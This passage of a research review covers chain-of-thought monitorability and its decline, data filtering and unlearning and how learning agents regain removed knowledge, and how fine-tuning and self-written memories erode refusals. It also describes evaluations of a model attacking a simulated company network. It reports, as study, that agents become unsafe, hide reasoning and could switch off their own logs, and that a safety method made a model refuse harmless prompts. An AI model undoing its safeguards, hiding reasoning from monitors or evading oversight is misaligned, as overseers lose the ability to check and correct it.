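Korbak and colleagues' explanation starts from the transformer, in which information moves from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a higher layer can return to a lower one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out, the model must use its own text as working memory. This doesn't guarantee that the text is readable, since a model could give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues say that models use words roughly as people do because they were pretrained on human writing. Monitoring therefore depends on the transformer, the imitation prior and text. It depends least on frozen weights, although further training can make the reasoning less readable.

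Models also write out reasoning that they could do silently, but this is only a tendency that training could remove. The guarantee for long reasoning is limited too, because some harmful actions need little thought and the text may omit part of the reasoning even when the task is hard. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer).

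OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said it would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

A model that reasons in hidden vectors leaves no written chain of thought to read. In one such design, the network feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without having to choose a word. Developers are attracted to this because a vector can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits. Researchers could still use probes on the vectors, but they would lose the chance to come across, while reading a chain of thought, a plan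 that nobody had thought to look for.

A model's reasoning can also become harder to monitor even if the model still writes it out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. At most lengths of output, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is disputed. According to Infobae, the news site The Information described a training technique that makes Astra more capable but hides its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that report confused but gave no details.

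A model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But if developers can't follow a model's reasoning, they have less evidence about why it behaved well.

This decline in monitorability may continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing and how far they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text solved more problems without writing, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins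 for monitorability, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already harder to monitor in some tests.

World-model planners start without this safeguard. A log of their candidate actions contains no reasons beyond the scores. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun mentioned work on dialogue systems that would plan in vectors and then use a language model to put the result into words. People could read that text, but the system would write it only after it had finished planning, so a monitor would have to trust that the language model had described the plan accurately.

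## Does filtering training data limit an agent that learns from experience?

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can keep a language model ignorant of a subject, even if someone later tries to teach the model about it. An agent that keeps learning can fill some of the gaps itself by looking up the missing facts or working them out. Filtering therefore limits such an agent only to the extent that those facts are hard to look up or work out.

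Developers can keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, or remove it after pretraining by unlearning. Both methods matter most to developers who publish their weights, since anyone who downloads a model can train it further.

### A model that never studied the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that has both medical and harmful uses. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught. They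 used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens in one of their two filtered models. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

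The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains the network so that its activations on dangerous text point in a direction unrelated to the original. Before any attack, it did about as well as filtering, and better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards of this kind. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

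O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 305 million tokens as a large amount. It is about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining, and each attack took roughly 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, although they contain only harmless stand-ins.

The filter gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models the abstract of a paper that contained each answer, and the filtered models then did well. Models with circuit breaking failed to use the abstract, but no model resisted fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together. The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find the same abstract without the model, but that is less reassuring if the model is an agent that acts on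 what it finds. However, the questions were written so that anyone could answer them from the abstract, which is much easier than completing a project that depends on hundreds of such facts.

### How unlearning works and why it fades

A widely used unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning or RMU, fine-tunes the model to lower

loss = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

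h(x) is the activation vector at one layer for a text x, and h₀(x) is the same vector in the original model. The first term averages over unwanted text and pulls the activations towards c times a fixed random vector u. The second term, weighted by α, averages over other text and keeps the activations close to h₀(x). When a prompt involves the unwanted subject, later layers receive something close to noise and the model answers badly.

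Training on this loss need not remove the facts from the weights. Further training may only have to undo the misdirection, which is much quicker than learning the subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a small model trained on Wikipedia. After RMU had suppressed biology, 50 steps of fine-tuning on 13 million biology tokens restored the model to the level of one that had not undergone unlearning. A model trained without articles on biology and related sciences needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens to reach that level.

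Conversation can also restore unlearned knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an unlearned model played a student while another language model coached it over several rounds. The student recovered part of the lost knowledge, but recovery was less complete when the researchers had removed a larger share.

An agent that updates its weights is in effect always fine-tuning itself. The Wikipedia result for circuit breaking therefore suggests that suppressing knowledge after pretraining may not last in such an agent, because the agent might recover the knowledge while learning something unrelated.

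### More precise filters and stronger suppression

Dropping whole documents removes useful text and misses fragments of unwanted material in otherwise harmless pages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder to label sample texts, trained a small classifier on those labels, and replaced the tokens it classified as medical in the training data with a blank marker.

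Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from pages that a search tool provides.

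Shilov and colleagues train the model on the unwanted text but confine what it learns from that text to a small part of each transformer block. In their Wikipedia model, this part is one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. Text labelled as biology updates only these reserved weights. They train on some of the other text with the reserved weights switched off, so that the network learns to work without them, and on the rest with all weights active and updated. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

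This method still works when some labels are missing. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, but the final model's Spanish was only as good as normal training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would produce. The biology version resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did, and it used about 5 or 6% extra computing power.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

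| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, relearning took 20 times as much text with DETER as with document filtering alone, and DETER did little harm to general abilities. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in that model's pretraining, and every model reached the target.

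These figures are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests measure different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer specific questions correctly. Glarou and Jaggi compared models fine-tuned on medical papers with an unfiltered model without that fine-tuning, so some of the quick improvement probably came from learning the papers' style. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both training and testing, so their filtered models had already been trained on that style, and relearning took 85 to 92 million tokens.

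*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method intended to limit later learning directly. The method pushes the inputs of selected units far into the negative range, where their activation function is nearly flat. Gradients through those units are then close to zero, so further training changes them very little. In principle this could also slow learning in an agent that updates its own weights, but it would not affect what the agent writes in its notes.

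### Learning from data that nobody filtered

Filtering relies on the developer controlling all the data the system will ever learn from. The developer of a chat model with frozen weights has nearly all of this control, and the main exception is the prompt. But if a company trains an agent without medical text and then puts it to work in a pharmacy's warehouse, with web access and the ability to learn, the agent could learn the medical information that was filtered out.

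1. The agent fails at a task because it doesn't know how two medicines interact.
2. It searches the web, and the page it finds becomes part of its input. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can use such a page.
3. If no page has the answer, the agent can run a calculation or a simulation, or look for patterns in the pharmacy's records. The results are new data that no filter has checked.
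4. It saves what it found as a note, or a weight update makes it part of the network.
5. On the next task it starts with that knowledge, which also helps it to search better.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured the second step, though with unlearning instead of filtering. Their unlearning method works like preference fine-tuning, but it uses only rejected answers, which are the facts to forget. On questions about public figures, unlearning lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 57.7 to 44.6. With search and other tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, which is higher than the original model's score without tools and close to its 74.6 with them.

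Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to penalise the agent for looking up or revealing the forgotten facts, while rewarding normal use of its tools. This lowered the score with tools to 47.5. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge but poorly for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Training an agent not to look up facts makes the safeguard depend on a tendency again, because the agent could still find them if its behaviour changed.

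Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that a fact can survive in summaries, user profiles and search indexes after someone deletes the original note from an agent's memory. Their benchmark uses invented authors to test whether an agent can recover a forgotten fact through its weights, memory or tools. They count an agent as having forgotten only if even the most effective combination of route and strategy recovers very little. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes how an agent can also regenerate a deleted note from knowledge in its weights. An agent trained on filtered data avoids this at first because its weights never held the fact, but not after it has learned the fact from experience.

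The speed of recovery depends on how much the agent reads and how widely it shares what it learns. An agent running continuously at 50 tokens a second processes 4.3 million a day. If 1% of them concern the withheld subject, it needs 19 years to see the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*. A thousand copies that pool their weight updates need one week. The comparison is rough, since an agent learns less about a subject from everyday experience than from selected papers.

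### Why filtering still slows the agent down

A filtered agent has to spend time and money acquiring facts that an unfiltered one already has. Its searches and purchases leave records that people can check. Rathi and Radford add that a model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives a monitor more text to examine, provided the model still reasons in readable text.

Filtering may also make the agent worse at choosing what to look for. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. An agent that separates a field's topics this poorly would probably search the field badly, at least at first.

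How much filtering limits an agent depends most on the kind of fact removed. Suppose a medicine has a half-life of six hours. An agent that knows this can calculate that (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, remains after a day, so leaving that figure out of the training data achieves nothing. The half-life itself has to come from measurements on patients or from a record of them. A rare side effect is even harder to discover, and an agent can't replace the necessary trial by thinking longer. If the medicine harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

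Filtering therefore gives little protection in mathematics, in finding software bugs, or in any other field where a computer can check a guess. AlphaProof, for example, generated far more proofs by checking its guesses than it started with. An agent can also easily rediscover facts about its own situation. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could filter out material on honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, so that models know less about how people test them. But an agent that keeps learning could infer from past corrections that it is being watched.

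Results that need a laboratory, a long wait or many human subjects are much better candidates for filtering. But an agent can look up such a result in seconds once it is on an open web page. Filtering an agent's training data therefore has to be combined with limits on what the agent can search, what laboratory equipment it can use and what it may store. O'Brien and colleagues suggest one such arrangement for models that stay on the developer's servers, in which the model lacks the knowledge and only trusted users can connect it to a database that has it.

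The developer might be able to continue using Shilov and colleagues' method after release by leaving the reserved weights in the agent and resetting them regularly. In Shilov and colleagues' language experiment, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights even without masking, which is encouraging. But they didn't test the method on an agent that keeps learning, and a reset wouldn't erase the agent's stored notes.

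Filtering doesn't depend much on the transformer, since a developer can filter the training data for any network. A world-model planner with frozen weights, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, learns nothing after release, so the effect of filtering its recordings would last. It could still combine familiar movements into a harmful sequence that nobody had recorded. Ineffable Intelligence plans a system that starts without pretraining, which would have no collected text to filter. Its developers could only restrict the environments in which it learns.

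### An experiment on practice

None of the experiments above tests whether an agent trained on filtered data regains the missing knowledge through its own practice. O'Brien and colleagues supplied the text themselves, and Chen and colleagues studied models looking up facts they had once known.

A direct test could use an invented branch of chemistry, which would pose no real danger and whose answers would not appear in any other source. An agent could calculate some of its facts from others, but could measure the rest only by running a slow simulated experiment. Researchers would train one model on text that includes this chemistry, a second on the same text without it, and a third on the full text before making it unlearn the chemistry. All three would then work as agents on tasks where the chemistry is useful but never the stated goal. Some copies would have a search tool, some the simulated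 laboratory, some both and some neither. Within each group, half the copies would learn by storing notes and half by updating their weights.

At regular intervals, the researchers would copy each agent, erase the copy's notes, disconnect its tools and test it on the chemistry. This would separate what the agent had stored in its weights from what it could look up. The main result would be the number of tasks the filtered agent needs to match the unfiltered one, counted separately for facts it could calculate and facts it had to measure. If filtering works as the medical examples suggest, filtered agents should quickly learn the facts they can calculate, but should learn the facts that require measurement only if they have a laboratory or a search tool.

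The test also needs a group of agents whose simulated laboratory returns false results. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately wrong biology, and this often raised the models' benchmark scores, perhaps because they had become better at guessing. If agents given false results improved as much as the others, the gains would not be evidence that the agents had rediscovered the chemistry.

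## Does safety training last when an agent keeps learning?

Safety training can wear off when a language model keeps learning, even from harmless material. Training on a hundred ordinary examples can make a model answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. Agents with fixed weights have also become less careful after saving notes on what worked. When the weights do change, mixing a few old safety examples into the new training data prevents most of the loss. All these experiments used language models that learned fairly little after their original training, so they are weak evidence about an agent that learns most of what it knows after release.

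### Refusals lost to harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained language models on ordinary tasks with no harmful content. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after only 100 examples. Similar fine-tuning did much less damage to knowledge. A model trained to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy.

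One proposed reason is that the weights of a safety-trained model lie in a "safe basin", a region they must stay in for refusals to work. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), training for a new task can move the weights out of this region when the best settings for the task lie elsewhere. The edges of the basin are steep, so refusals can fail suddenly rather than gradually.

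A second explanation is that models return towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more text than safety training did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5 on two sets of 3,000 harmless examples. One set had large gradients, meaning that training on them would change the weights a lot, and the other had moderate gradients. The large-gradient set left the model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18) and further from its safety-trained version (0.25, against 0.17). Many large-gradient examples called for an answer of a few words where the safety-trained model would have written much more.

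Guo and colleagues propose that a pretrained model already represents harmful content, and that safety training mostly teaches the late layers to turn that representation into a refusal. They compared the scores of refusal words and compliance words at every layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Copying activations between the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning showed that the late layers determine which signal ends up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. If this account is right, a probe for harmful requests might still work after the model stops refusing them.

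Harmful new data may do deeper damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1-8B on ten harmful examples weakened and shifted the internal pattern behind refusal. This doesn't contradict what Guo and colleagues found with harmless examples, because harmful ones train the model directly against refusing.

### Protecting refusals while the weights change

Networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusal as the earlier skill and tried remedies from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a sequence of tasks. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on a new task, such as school mathematics or programming.

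Replay keeps some of the old examples. In the version called DER, the developer stores unsafe prompts together with the output scores z that the safety-trained model gave, and adds a cost for departing from them:

loss = L_new + λ E‖f(x) − z‖²

L_new is the loss on the new task and f(x) stands for the current model's scores. Another replay method, A-GEM, uses the stored examples to check each update. If the new task's gradient g conflicts with the gradient s of the safety examples, so that g · s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

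g ← g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, stores no examples. It makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for safety:

loss = L_new + (λ/2) ∑ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety behaviour is to the weight θᵢ. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the network's final activations on the new data. The table gives attack success and task scores as percentages.

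| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

Replay kept nearly all the refusals and lowered the maths score by two or three points. EWC protected refusals poorly in the maths test and more than halved the programming score. Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest a reason for the weak protection. In most layers, safety behaviour became about a hundred times less sensitive to changes in the weights after safety training, but harmless fine-tuning then made it 11 times more sensitive in part of the last layer. EWC measures sensitivity once, before the new training starts, so it may give too little protection to weights that become critical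 later. Neither study tested this explanation.

The replay methods differed more when a tenth of the new maths data was harmful. Attack success was 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. DER used 250 stored safety examples in that test, and with only 50, attack success was still just 3.5%. But DER also made the model too cautious, so that it refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning.

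Bach and colleagues wanted a method that needs no stored safety data and keeps working through several tasks. For each batch of training examples, their algorithm discards those with unusually high or low loss, computes the size of the gradient for each of the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch with gradients closest to the median size. They trained each of three models successively on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the stages of training.

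| Model | Plain | Random fifth | KL penalty | EWC | Selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

Using less data explains only part of the improvement, since training on a random fifth of the data helped much less. A KL penalty towards the safety-trained model made almost no difference. Selection didn't reduce what the models learned. Their average task scores rose by 2 and 4 points on the two Qwen models and stayed level on LLaMA. However, selection needed 51% more computing power, and attack success still varied widely between stages. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced attack success further, but also lowered task performance by 1 or 2 points.

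It isn't clear how widely this works, because Guo and colleagues found that high-gradient, low-gradient and random examples all did similar damage, though the studies used different models and amounts of data. Guo and colleagues also tested LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and an optimiser that avoids sharp changes in the loss. Both reduced the early collapse, but the protection weakened as the amount of new data grew, which is a bad sign for an agent that never stops learning. Alssum and Bach and their colleagues used LoRA in all their main tests, so their remedies only had to counter relatively small changes.

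People chose the training data in these experiments. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that produce their own. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model invent programming tasks and learn by solving them. Safety scores fell in every self-trained model, declining gradually over 200 training steps. Several of the models started from base versions without the usual safety training, so they had less safe behavior to lose than a finished chat model.

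SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it has failed, is a more worrying case. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this practice, but did neither afterwards. Later safety training doesn't always repair such damage. It raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the model's rate before the damage.

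### Notes on what worked

An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a programming agent, summarises its past attempts into strategies and adds them to its input. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and about a quarter now got neither a refusal nor a working program. A comparison with unrelated notes of the same length would show how much of this change came from the agent's experience rather than from having any long text about programming in the input.

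In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they received. Then they gave seven leading models a new request for which the highest-rated type of action would be wrong. In one medical case, calm reassurance had been rated highly, and the model advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the memories.

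This shows that capable models will follow a misleading record, but not how often an agent would collect one. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60 and then failed abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had given a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. The researchers later traced the cause in their logs, but a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

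Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful shortcuts in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Pairs of agents in SEABench

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that update themselves with copies that don't. The agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 linked files, including emails, appointments, health records and bank data. The model's weights stay fixed, but the evolving agent can rewrite its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, depending on the test.

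Each of the 48 sequences starts with five ordinary tasks in which the agent gets feedback and can update itself. The researchers then switch updating off and give both agents five tasks that test whether the updates cause harm. Every test has a safe solution. The agents get feedback on whether they completed a task, but never on whether they did so safely.

Across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna), the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged ones failed none. The unchanged agents had no failures because an automated search had looked for tests that they passed and the evolving agents failed. Das and colleagues also report results for every version of a test that the search tried. On these, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). This gap is a better guide to how evolution affects safety, though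 the search may have widened it too. In 242 cases, only the unchanged agent failed, so evolution doesn't make every answer less safe.

The updates raised the agents' task completion rate on the 720 selected tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. This gives developers a reason to let agents update themselves despite the risk.

Changes to tools and skills were the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. They are also harder to monitor. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless even when it uses a tool whose code leaks private data.

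### How a good lesson becomes a bad rule

Suppose an assistant arranges a plumber's visit but leaves out the door code. The plumber can't get in and the user complains, so the assistant writes itself a rule to include all access details whenever it arranges a visit. The next plumber gets in and the user is happy. A month later, the assistant invites forty people to a garden party and sends them all the door code.

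The rule was sensible given everything the assistant had seen. Its feedback covered only visits by people who needed the code, so it had no indication that the rule should be limited to them. SEABench contains many failures of this kind, in which an agent turns a fix for one task into an instruction beginning "always". In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have done so by default. Shao and colleagues describe a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent reused it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify a patient.

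Fine-tuning on harmless data can go wrong in a similar way. Every example in a set of maths problems has an answer, so training rewards the model for answering and never for refusing. Replaying earlier safety examples supplies the missing refusals. An agent could do the same for its notes and tools by testing each new rule, before saving it, on old cases where it might cause harm. One test invitation to a stranger would be enough to catch the door code problem, but someone has to think of that case first.

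### When most of the learning comes after release

None of these experiments tests an agent that learns most of its abilities while in use. The models could already program and hold a conversation, and they then learned from at most tens of thousands of examples, a few hundred training steps or a set of notes. An agent like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans would have no human-like pretrained behaviour to fall back on if its safety training failed.

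Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the goals of an agent that keeps learning could in effect change even if nobody tampered with them. People make discoveries by generating ideas, keeping the ones that work and building on those. An AI that did the same could go far beyond what its developers taught it. Along the way, it would discover new plans and come to think differently about its surroundings. Even if it meant well at one moment, Byrnes writes, it would become a different AI as it ran. For example, an agent might learn not to deceive people when the only deception it knows is making false statements. If it later discovers that it can mislead people just as well by choosing which true facts to report, its old training doesn't settle whether this counts as deception.

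Fixing the goal in code doesn't remove the problem. LeCun's planner has guardrails that no later training changes, but they depend on features that could change if the encoder kept learning. Suppose the encoder describes a scene with two numbers, the robot's speed and its distance from a wall, and a guardrail limits the first number. If an update swaps the two numbers, the robot does its job as well as before, because the planner's task score is a sum over all the features and their order doesn't affect it. But the guardrail now limits the robot's distance from the wall instead of its speed. Real updates would mix thousands of features less neatly. Engineers could recalibrate this guardrail with recordings in which they know the speed, but they have no such measurement for deception.

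One reply to Byrnes is that an agent's early values would guide what it learns later. An agent that cared about people could avoid experiences likely to make it care less, much as people avoid drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes uses the same example to show that an agent with a bad goal could also avoid the experiences that would correct it. So the reply works only if the early values are good and the agent can tell which experiences would change them. The agents in SEABench couldn't reliably do this even for rules they had written themselves. People do usually stay decent through decades of learning, but Byrnes credits this to innate social drives, which keep rewarding kindness.

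Safety training can also continue for as long as the agent learns. The replay results support this for small updates, and Byrnes agrees that a reward function that stays active corrects most mistakes that can be undone. The difficulty is producing the right corrections for new behaviour. Stored refusals only show how the agent should treat old requests, so a person or another AI would have to judge plans that nobody had thought of when training started.

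Byrnes doubts that they could. If an agent has spent six months building up a company, each of its decisions depends on what it learned in that time. Checking one decision in a thousand might take almost as much work as redoing the whole project. An AI supervisor that learned everything the agent had learned might change in the same way. This objection is stronger for harms that take background knowledge to recognize. A supervisor might need all six months of background to see that a new pricing plan cheats the customers, but needs none to see that the agent has switched off its own logs.

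## What does a dangerous capability evaluation show about an agent that changes?

A dangerous capability evaluation shows what one version of an AI system could do on a set of tasks with a certain amount of help. The result stays valid until the next release if the system's weights are frozen, but if the agent keeps learning, it goes out of date at a rate nobody can yet predict. Most current tests also require the system to read, which is a separate problem for agents without language.

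### From a test score to a release

An evaluation of a language model usually has four steps:

1. Evaluators choose tasks that stand for a harmful ability. They can't let a model attack a real company, so they build a simulated one.
2. They try to draw out the model's best performance with clear instructions, tools and a large budget of tokens.
3. They compare the result with a threshold.
4. If the result is well below the threshold, they infer that the released model can't do the harmful thing either.

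*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) adds that evaluators commonly test the version due for release, versions with extra fine-tuning, and versions without safety training. The other versions help show whether a model that refuses to write an exploit is still able to write one.

Thresholds are often descriptions rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at an AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to judge what a score means. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model with its standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

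The tasks need an interface the system can use, and step 2 needs a way to make the system try. Without both, a low score may result from the test rather than from a lack of capability. Step 4 also assumes that people will use the same system the evaluators tested.

### A simulated attack on a company

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In the simpler tests, the model had to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level versions of these tests, which no model had completed before April 2025.

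*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harder test, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes finding machines, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A controlling program lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting, with the hacking tools of Kali Linux, and compresses earlier text when it gets too long.

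Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the test didn't measure its best performance. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but draws no conclusion about well-defended ones.

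Ten attempts are also too few to show that a system can't do a task. A system that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20.

AISI soon received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result suggests a real improvement. AISI points out that such jumps don't always require a new release. Even with frozen weights, evaluators have to check that they tested the right version.

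### The same attack without language

A black-box evaluation measures only what a system does. The scoring in The Last Ones can therefore work on any kind of AI, because evaluators can check whether the data left the database without knowing what kind of system took it. The rest of the evaluation assumes a language model, because its instructions, tools and budget all consist of text.

To run the test on a world-model planner that has no language, evaluators could give it the network's state as a list of numbers and let it choose commands from a menu. The table is an estimate of what the planner could attempt, because AISI's reports cover only language models.

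| Part of the attack | What the planner could attempt |
|---|---|
| Finding machines | Most of it, by scanning systematically |
| Breaking into a program | Some of it, by trying attacks from the menu, but without understanding a manual or an error message |
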